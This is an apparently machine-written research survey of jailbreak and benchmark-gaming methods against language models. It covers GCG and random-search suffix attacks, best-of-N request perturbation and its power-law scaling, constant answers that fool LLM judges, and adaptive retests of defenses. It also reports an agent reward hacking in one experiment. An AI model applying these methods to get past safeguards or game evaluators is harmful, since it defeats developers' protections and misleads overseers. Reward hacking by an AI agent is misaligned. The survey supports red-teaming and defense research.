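Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n selection with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers without always choosing the best one. They note that Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same weighting in a gentler version of best-of-n selection, and that Aminian and colleagues (2025) studied it with imperfect reward models. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025) among researchers who reduce over-optimization by making reward estimates more pessimistic or by combining several reward models.

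### A constant answer that won chatbot comparisons

Language models also serve as judges in public benchmarks, where a good score can bring a new chatbot a lot of publicity. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a chatbot 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 to judge whether each answer is better than a reference model's. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same useless answer to every instruction.

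Answers consisting only of self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that GPT-4 could no longer identify which text it was supposed to compare. That answer won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length.

They improved it by adding a prefix and using random search to find the wording that made the judge most likely to pick the null model. They assumed that a cheater could not see the benchmark's instructions, so they ran the search for 384 steps on ten instructions from a public dataset. For the other two benchmarks, they used fewer instructions and steps. The same version of GPT-4 judged all three benchmarks.

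| Benchmark | Best verified chatbot, October 2024 | Handwritten constant answer | After random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval's length adjustment was meant to make the benchmark harder to cheat, since judges tend to favor long answers. The null model's answer was short, so the adjustment helped it.

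Random search worked against GPT-4 only after a person had found the weakness. Optimized text without the handwritten part did not work on AlpacaEval. The search contributed far more when two open models were the judges. After the length adjustment, the handwritten answer won only 2.9% of comparisons judged by Llama-3-8B and 0.4% of those judged by Llama-3-70B, and a longer search of 8,192 steps raised these to 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to confuse at first because they were worse at following instructions.

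They also tried two defenses. The first kept the judge's real instructions secret and published only reworded versions. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, they ran the search on four reworded versions, and the resulting answer won 92.1% of comparisons under the real instructions. The second was a filter that rejects answers with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the reference model's answers to avoid rejecting legitimate ones, and the handwritten answer passed.

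## Random search against language models trained to refuse

Zheng and colleagues used random search to find wording that a judge would reward. The same method can find wording that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The main competing method is GCG, a gradient attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

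### How GCG works

GCG adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, to a harmful request. The attacker wants the model to open its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun to comply usually goes on. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the request with its suffix, y is the agreeable opening, and p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. Each step goes like this:

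1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix.
2. For each position, list the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising according to the gradient.
3. Build 512 candidates. Each one changes a single token, at a random position, to a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every candidate and record its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, even if it is worse than the current suffix, and start again.

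A standard run repeats this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. The method uses the gradient only to shortlist changes. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change one token in the suffix. The gradient cuts these to 5,120, or less than 1%. The method then picks 512 of them at random and uses the model's outputs to choose the best one.

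GCG's success depends heavily on how it samples candidates. AutoPrompt, an older attack, ranks replacements in the same way but tries them at only one position per step. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt forced Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, while GCG succeeded in 88%. Two methods that treat the suffix as continuous to follow the gradient more directly never succeeded.

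### Why gradients are a poor guide to words

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. To predict what happens when token v replaces token u, GCG in effect uses a straight-line approximation:

L(v) ≈ L(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇L

Here e_u and e_v are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at the current token. The approximation is accurate for small changes in the embedding, but replacing a token usually makes a large one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that models handle badly, argues that GCG tests large batches to make up for these inaccurate predictions.

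*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the ranking also conflates direction and distance. Suppose one replacement moves the embedding 1 unit in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and another moves it 3 units at 60 degrees to that direction. The predicted improvements are 1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so GCG prefers the second, although most of its movement is sideways and it goes further from the point where the prediction is reliable. When the attack ranked replacements by direction first, it succeeded more often and needed fewer steps.

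In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gradient helps GCG. They used the standard test for SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. In this test, the attacker tries to make the model output one particular word. They compared GCG with a version that was identical except that its shortlist for each position held 256 random tokens instead of tokens chosen using the gradient. Both methods ran on the same 50 examples from the same starting suffixes, with 512 candidates at each of 500 steps.

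With one run per example, GCG's best loss was on average 0.7 higher (worse) than the gradient-free version's. Averaged over several runs, it was 0.2 lower, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across examples. That implies a standard error of about 0.35, so the true difference could easily be zero. The two methods also used nearly the same amount of compute, because one gradient per step adds little to 512 evaluations.

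Single runs varied a lot, and averaging them removed the large differences between GCG and its twin. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports similar variation when using GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Success depended heavily on the starting text, and parallel runs often ended with very different losses. A comparison based on one run of each method could therefore favor either by luck.

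Pandya and colleagues blame the usual loss function, which they think produces gradients with little useful information. They had more success by first following the gradient of a loss that measures how much of the model's attention goes to the attacker's instruction, then finishing with ordinary GCG. With 20 extra tokens, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 20%, a difference of only three examples out of 40. With up to 25 tokens, it succeeded on 75% and 57% of examples against two models defended by SecAlign. Gradients can therefore be useful for attacking these models, but the usual loss makes poor use of them.

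### Random search over a suffix

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without gradients altogether. All three had worked on Square Attack, and their method for text is much like it:

1. Put the harmful request into a handwritten template and add a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. Change a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
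3. Query the model and read the probability that its reply will begin with a chosen compliant word.
4. Keep the change if that probability rose. Otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat for up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts.

One run of the search was usually enough, so a typical attack took at most 10,000 queries, about a twenty-fifth of GCG's standard limit. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need the probabilities of possible first words in the model's reply, which only some companies provide.

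The test used 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. By this measure, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on almost every model they attacked, including several from OpenAI, Google and Meta. (A perfect grade doesn't guarantee that an answer would be of any use to a criminal, as they acknowledge.)

Andriushchenko and colleagues got their most striking result on R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model adversarially trained against GCG. In earlier tests, GCG had succeeded on 6% of requests and the best attack on 61%. Their attack succeeded on all 50 requests. The earlier tests used different requests and a different judge, so the gap between 61% and 100% only roughly shows how much stronger the new attack was.

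### How much of the credit belongs to the search?

The attack combines the template, random search and what Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer, which means starting the search from a suffix that worked on an easier request. The table shows the success rate as they added each part. A dash means they reported no separate figure.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer too |
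|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, second template | 90% | 100% | – |

Random search contributed nothing to the result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the template was enough, and little to the result on R2D2. With the standard template, random search and self-transfer together broke only two more requests out of 50 on R2D2. The adversarial training therefore resisted random search about as well as it had resisted GCG, as long as the prompt had the structure that R2D2 had learned to refuse. A person defeated the training by writing a different kind of prompt, and random search added only the last five requests.

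The same was true of GPT-4o. The standard template failed on every request, and adding random search barely helped, but a template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests.

On Llama 3, by contrast, the template alone never worked, and adding random search raised the success rate to 100%. This is the clearest success for the search itself, although it still used the template. The published GCG results on these models come from other papers, which ran GCG without the template, so they can't show whether random search chooses suffixes better than GCG does.

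Self-transfer doubled the success rate on Llama 2, to 100% from a single start. The previous best attack, which used another language model to rephrase requests persuasively, succeeded on 46% with one start and 92% with ten. But gradient attacks also benefit from sharing work between requests. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG separately on each request to Llama 2, it succeeded on 56%. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests at once worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones.

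Some of the attack's success may also have been luck. A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes comply with a prompt it would normally refuse, and an attacker who queries it thousands of times gets many chances. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) removes this effect by making the target model always choose its most likely word, and notes that this made random search harder.

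Randomness in a model's outputs can also hinder the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times and got varying probabilities for the first word, even with settings meant to prevent this. Because of this variation, the search sometimes keeps a useless change or discards a good one. It still worked on most requests, though less efficiently. The team could not run the search on Anthropic's Claude models because they did not provide probabilities. Suffixes found on GPT-4 transferred to some Claude models but failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The team broke those two models with a method that needed no search.

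The same team also won a 2024 competition to find secret trigger phrases that the organizers had planted in five language models. Random search over all 32,001 tokens would have been very inefficient, but the five models came from the same original, so the team compared their embeddings to look for tokens that training had changed unusually much. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, few enough for random search to work. The winning entry used gradients on some of the models and scored slightly better than random search alone.

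### RAILS and the claim of parity

Templates make it hard to tell what a search contributes, so *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) removed them. Its attack, RAILS, starts from a plain request and a suffix. At each step it makes a batch of random token swaps, measures the loss of each, and keeps the best. This is essentially GCG without the shortlist, like the version that Pandya and colleagues tested.

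On Llama 2 7B, RAILS and GCG used the same suffix length and 250,000 evaluations each. The core of RAILS succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests and GCG on 45% (±5 points). This supports the paper's claim that random local search can match a gradient attack. It fits less well with the paper's claim that "naive random search" fails because there are too many possible prompts, since the core of RAILS is itself close to naive random search.

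*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compared one completely random suffix per request, with no search, against a version of GCG that predicts gradients instead of computing them. The random suffixes did much worse in every setting where the GCG variant worked at all. So it matters that an attack improves its suffix step by step, even if it can sometimes do this without the gradient.

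The full version of RAILS, which adds a stricter loss and a better way of choosing the final suffix, succeeded on 80% of requests with the same budget. The stricter loss ignores later words in the desired opening until the model gets the earlier ones right. Removing it lowered the success rate only to 77%. A suffix with the lowest loss may get the model to begin with the desired opening and then refuse, so RAILS picks 100 of the suffixes it has tried, half with the lowest losses and half from different stages of the search. It generates the full answer to each, and a classifier checks which answers are harmful.

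Most of the improvement came from this last selection step, which GCG didn't use. The step doesn't depend on random search, so GCG could probably gain from it too. The gap between 80% and 45% is therefore a reason to check full answers, but it doesn't show that random swaps beat gradients.

Nurlanov and colleagues also report a larger gap on Llama 2, 90.2% for RAILS against 43.9% for GCG, but this was not a comparison at equal compute. The GCG figure comes from earlier papers, while RAILS tested about 614,000 suffixes in its main runs. On Llama 3, the template-based attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues had a published success rate of 95.0%, slightly above the 92.7% for RAILS.

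RAILS doesn't use gradients, so it can score the same text on models that split text into tokens differently. This is hard to do with GCG, because its gradients refer to the tokens of one vocabulary. Suffixes that RAILS optimized on a mixed group of open models transferred to Gemini Pro 1.5 on 51.2% of requests, compared with 12.5% for GCG. On GPT-4 Turbo the rates were much closer, at 22.0% for RAILS and 19.5% for GCG.

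### An equal-cost test that gradients won

*Claudini* (2026) reports a much larger comparison, of 33 existing attacks, in which random search did badly. Each attack optimized a 15-token suffix to make a model output a given sequence of ten random tokens. Each got 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, enough for roughly 300,000 evaluations of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for five of the attacks.

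| Attack | Uses gradients? | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best refinement of GCG | Yes | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Genetic algorithm | No | 8.66 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
| Random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues | No | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 11.11 | 10.52 | 13.01 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an average gap of 7.9 between GCG and random search means GCG typically made the desired output more than 2,000 times as likely as random search did. However, three gradient attacks did worse than RAILS.

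The test isolated the quality of the search by deliberately removing the templates, previously successful suffixes and judges, all of which had helped random search succeed on real requests. *Claudini* warns that an attack that ranks low on this test isn't necessarily weak in practice. But the results contradict any general claim that gradients over words are useless.

The results on Llama 2 probably differ because the tasks do. Many different suffixes may be able to make a chat model begin its answer agreeably, so random swaps soon find one. Very few suffixes will make a model output ten unrelated tokens in order, so a shortlist that is only slightly better than chance can make a large difference over hundreds of steps. The near-tie that Pandya and colleagues found may have another explanation. They tested models trained to resist this kind of attack, and the usual gradients may be especially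 uninformative for such models.

Gradient attacks also did best in a more realistic part of *Claudini*. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing attack, a refinement of GCG, got 47.5% of 40 harmful queries past it. The researchers then had AI agents write new attack algorithms, test them and build on the best ones. The strongest new algorithm raised the rate to 80%. Other algorithms developed this way succeeded on every example against a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing attack, after tuning, succeeded on 82%.

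All the new algorithms used gradients, but the agents found them by trial and error, guided by a score. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning old methods. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent began reward hacking by trying many random seeds and starting new runs from its best earlier suffix. This improved the score on the training query but not the success rate on new queries.

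### Newer models

The closed models in these tests of random search date from 2023 and 2024, so the 100% success rates are weak evidence about the systems that companies offer at the end of 2026. The attack also needs word probabilities, which a company can withhold, and often thousands of queries, which it can limit. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that repeated hostile queries can get an account suspended, so they allowed each attack at most 100 calls to the target per request, which would stop a 10,000-step search near its start.

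Handwritten templates need far fewer calls. In He and colleagues' test, a set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, including GPT-4o and two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Most of the automated attacks did worse with up to 100 calls. A new attack that combined a template with rewriting and random changes succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls. The template, which accounted for much of the 2024 attack's success, therefore still works on newer models, but the evidence for long random searches over a suffix still comes mainly from older ones.

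## Repeated random variation of a harmful request

Random search over a suffix needs to know how likely the model is to begin its reply with a certain word. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, describe a cruder attack that needs only the model's answers:

1. Take a harmful request and change its surface at random, by shuffling letters inside words, switching letters between upper and lower case, and replacing an occasional character. A person can still read the result.
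2. Send it to the model and have another model judge whether the answer is harmful.
3. If it isn't, go back to the original request, make new random changes and try again, up to N tries.

Each try is independent of the others, so this is repeated sampling. The attacker stops at the first success and doesn't rank the answers, so despite its name, the method isn't best-of-n selection by a reward.

The main test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 tries each. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Hughes and colleagues read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

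The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, when each was sent once without variation. With a hundred varied tries per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o tries cost about $9 in total. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful.

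Similar attacks worked with images and audio. With up to 7,200 tries, images of the request in random fonts, sizes and colors succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 33% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recordings with random changes in speed, pitch and background noise succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o's voice version. The NeurIPS version of the paper (Hughes et al., 2025) adds successful attacks on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

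### Repetition or variation?

Some of this success could be luck, because models choose words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues sent each unmodified request 500 times at the normal temperature of 1. On the strongest model from each of three companies, random variation succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repetition alone.

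A later test also found that repetition alone achieves little against well-trained models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, repeatedly sent each of 100 harmful requests without changing it. Within 80 tries, 11% of the requests succeeded against GPT-4o and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7% and 5% within five tries.

Varying the request works even when the model's own output has little randomness. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the text attack at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely word, success fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The drops for the other text models were between these two.

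They then took the prompts that had worked and sent each one another 100 times. On average, these prompts worked again only about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text alone the figure was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most successful prompts were therefore not dependable jailbreaks. But 46% is still far above the success rate of a plain request, so some variants must weaken the model's refusal a good deal, and the attacker then needs some luck with the model's choice of words. (The comparison flatters the variants somewhat, because the 46% covers only requests that the attack had already broken.)

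Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the changes that worked. When they showed models lists of successful and failed prompts, the models failed to identify what distinguished the two. This suggests the attack does not depend on any particular spelling trick. Refusal training seems to have missed small, scattered groups of variants of each request, and random variation tries enough variants to find one that works.

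The order of difficulty of the requests was similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. These differences in difficulty explain how success grows with the number of tries.

### Why success grows slowly

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the kind of input. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests that still fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, which implies that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides −log(ASR) by 1.9, so 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of requests.

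A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and audio. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models the attack broke most often.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that such a slow law is surprising. If each independent try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In the data from Best-of-N jailbreaking, they found this exponential pattern on each request and the power law only in the average over requests.

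The table uses invented probabilities to show how this can happen. In the last column, p varies across requests between 0 and 1 with density 0.3·p^(−0.7), so many requests have a very small p.

| Tries | Every p is 0.001 | Half are 0.01, half 0.0001 | p varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% | 89% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 82% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 97% |

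When every request is equally hard, the success rate rises from 10% to nearly 100% between 100 and 10,000 tries. With two groups, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones keep the average low. The last column follows a power law with b = 0.3, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

To get the general result, suppose that the density of p close to zero is C·p^(b−1). For large N, only requests with a very small p still resist, and for those (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN). The average chance of failure is then about

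∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−pN) dp = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant here. After N tries, the attack has broken most requests with p well above 1/N and few of those with p well below it. The curve therefore depends on how many requests remain below 1/N as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a distribution of this shape near zero.

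*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the original text attack on three small open models without added defenses, trying each of 100 requests 100 times. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.28% of individual tries succeeded. If every request had been equally hard, the attack would have succeeded on almost 99% of them within 100 tries, but it succeeded on 62%.

### Better forecasts, and doubts about the law

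Not every model follows the power law. In the 2024 data, success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request to that model within the available tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average rise.

Even where the power law holds, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates is a poor way to forecast, for reasons given in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). The points on the curve come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only for large N, in which case a line fitted to small N has the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p from the number of successes on each request, and they use more of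 the available tries on the hardest requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar method. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α from n tries per request. The forecast for a larger number N is

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

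For example, if 40% of requests resist 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 20% should resist 1,000. When this method used results from 100 tries to forecast success at 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that ranking attacks by a single try can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes succeeded less often than another automated attack on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth.

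*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent b is constant. In tests with up to 10,000 tries, b rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's model has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does, so the number that still resist falls faster and faster. When fitted to at most 100 variations per request, the model predicted the share of requests that would resist up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two AI models. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A rising exponent might also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the weaker models.

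Biroli also shows that the curve's shape depends on the size of the test set. Once only the hardest request in a set still resists, the average falls at least as fast as it does for that request, and the curve becomes exponential. A larger set would probably include harder requests and delay this change. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account of Llama 3 8B, but the fast rise may then depend on the 159 requests as much as on the model. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's letters. A smaller check with changed letters supported the same structure.

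For some requests, p may be zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar power law for coding and mathematics problems but multiplies it by a ceiling, which allows for problems that a model never solves. Experiments can't easily distinguish zero from a very small p. If 10,000 independent tries all fail, p could still be as high as about 0.0003 at the usual 95% confidence level. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually break any request, but that assumes the curve continues well past the range they tested.

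### From the hardest requests to the rarest failures

The power law for attacks depends on the requests where p is smallest. A developer preparing to release a model has the opposite concern, which is that a few queries out of millions may be unusually likely to produce something dangerous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst query will be:

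1. Collect a few hundred queries and estimate the probability p that each one produces the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 100, so the number of zeros has halved from four to two. If the trend follows a straight line, the number of zeros keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a p of 1 in 10, and the worst in 100,000 a p of about 1 in 3. A test of 1,000 queries, each sent once, could easily miss the problem.

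Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but only a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

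The forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries happen to score highest. They also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Someone who changes tactics after each failure breaks that assumption, so the method is better suited to large numbers of ordinary or repetitive queries than to those of a determined attacker.

### Judges that err more with every try

Repeated tries raise the chance of a judging error as well as the chance of a real success. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful would produce a false success on about 10% of requests after 100 tries, and on nearly all of them after 10,000.

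Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successful, while a stricter judge that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were counted 50%. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

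Even judges built to detect harmful answers disagree widely. Biroli found that one judge flagged 4.4% of a small model's answers as harmful, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check of 500 answers, a human agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

This is why the human review by Hughes and colleagues matters, but it may also have made the final success rates too low for some models, including Claude 3 Opus. The attack stopped as soon as the automatic judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though the attacker had not used all 10,000 tries.

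### Newer models

The best evidence on the commercial models of 2026 comes from a test that combined larger changes than random spelling. The research organization FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,000 random combinations of these techniques on each company's model in July 2026. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also tried 500 combinations put together by experts.

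| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, out of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak at random cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random draws were therefore enough to expose the weaker safeguards, but expert combinations worked 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The experts succeeded mostly on the same model-subject pairs where random draws did best, so their knowledge made the attack more efficient but revealed few new kinds of weakness.

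The zeros are good evidence that some companies can now defend against this kind of random attack, but they don't prove that no such jailbreak exists. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, as many as three in 1,000 combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and a universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than one harmful answer to one request.

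### Screening the prompts

Random spelling makes a prompt look suspicious, which a defender can try to detect. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to screen each prompt before it reached the chatbot. They asked this model several times whether the prompt was dangerous or an attempted jailbreak, and rejected the prompt if more than a third of the replies were yes.

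With Llama 3 8B as the screening model, this defense blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published and 99.8% of 1,000 successful prompts from a new run of the attack. It wrongly blocked one of 250 normal prompts, while a version using Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked none of the normal prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that such a screen would make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law. If so, 10,000 tries against a screened model would achieve as much as 20 tries against an unscreened one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fitted law predicts success on roughly 25% of requests at that point. This is an estimate because the prompts came from attacks on models without the screen, and nobody ran the attack against the whole system until something got through. A company can also limit the number of tries, which helps more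 when each success takes hundreds of times as many tries.

Zhang and colleagues' results show why a defense needs that kind of test. They studied SAGE, a defense that tells the chatbot to assess each request before answering it. With SAGE, the original random-spelling attack succeeded on at most 3% of requests after 100 tries, on the same three models where it had succeeded on 62% to 92% without a defense. The researchers then disguised each request in a different format and sent the identical prompt 100 times. This succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests on the three models, although a single try worked less than 5% of the time. When they counted only answers with practically useful details, the rates fell to 24%, 8% and 1%.

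Repetition helped the attacker because SAGE makes the chatbot judge the request and answer it in a single response, so each try brings a new judgment as well as a new answer. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of tries but let through a harmful answer to 12 of 100 requests. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries but let through harmful answers to a similar number of requests, 10. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, but they did not measure how much this would slow the system down or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

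## Twelve language-model defenses retested

SAGE looked strong until researchers designed an attack for it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported that they had found the same pattern in twelve other defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defenses were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

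"The Attacker Moves Second" attributes the earlier figures to weak tests. Some designers had tried only a fixed list of known attacks. Others had run a general method such as GCG on a small budget, without adapting it to the defense. Image researchers learned to distrust such tests after the 2018 retests, and Carlini worked on both those and the language-model retests.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

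Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the pool of candidates, or the method that generates them, and start again.

The gradient version was ordinary GCG, which the team used on only one defense.

In the reinforcement learning version, a language model without safety training wrote the prompts. In each of five rounds, it sent a prompt to the defended system and received the response and a score. The team ran 32 of these sessions on each target and used the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.

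In the evolutionary version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, writes the mutations. It receives the attacker's goal and a sample of earlier attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and tries to improve on them. The algorithm sorts attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best of each type, so near-copies of one idea can't fill the pool. The attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

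An injection either works or fails, which is too little information to guide a search, so Nasr and colleagues had another language model read the target's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

For the human version, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

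### Defenses based on prompts and training

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. RPO adds a piece of text, found using gradients, that makes the model more likely to refuse known jailbreaks.

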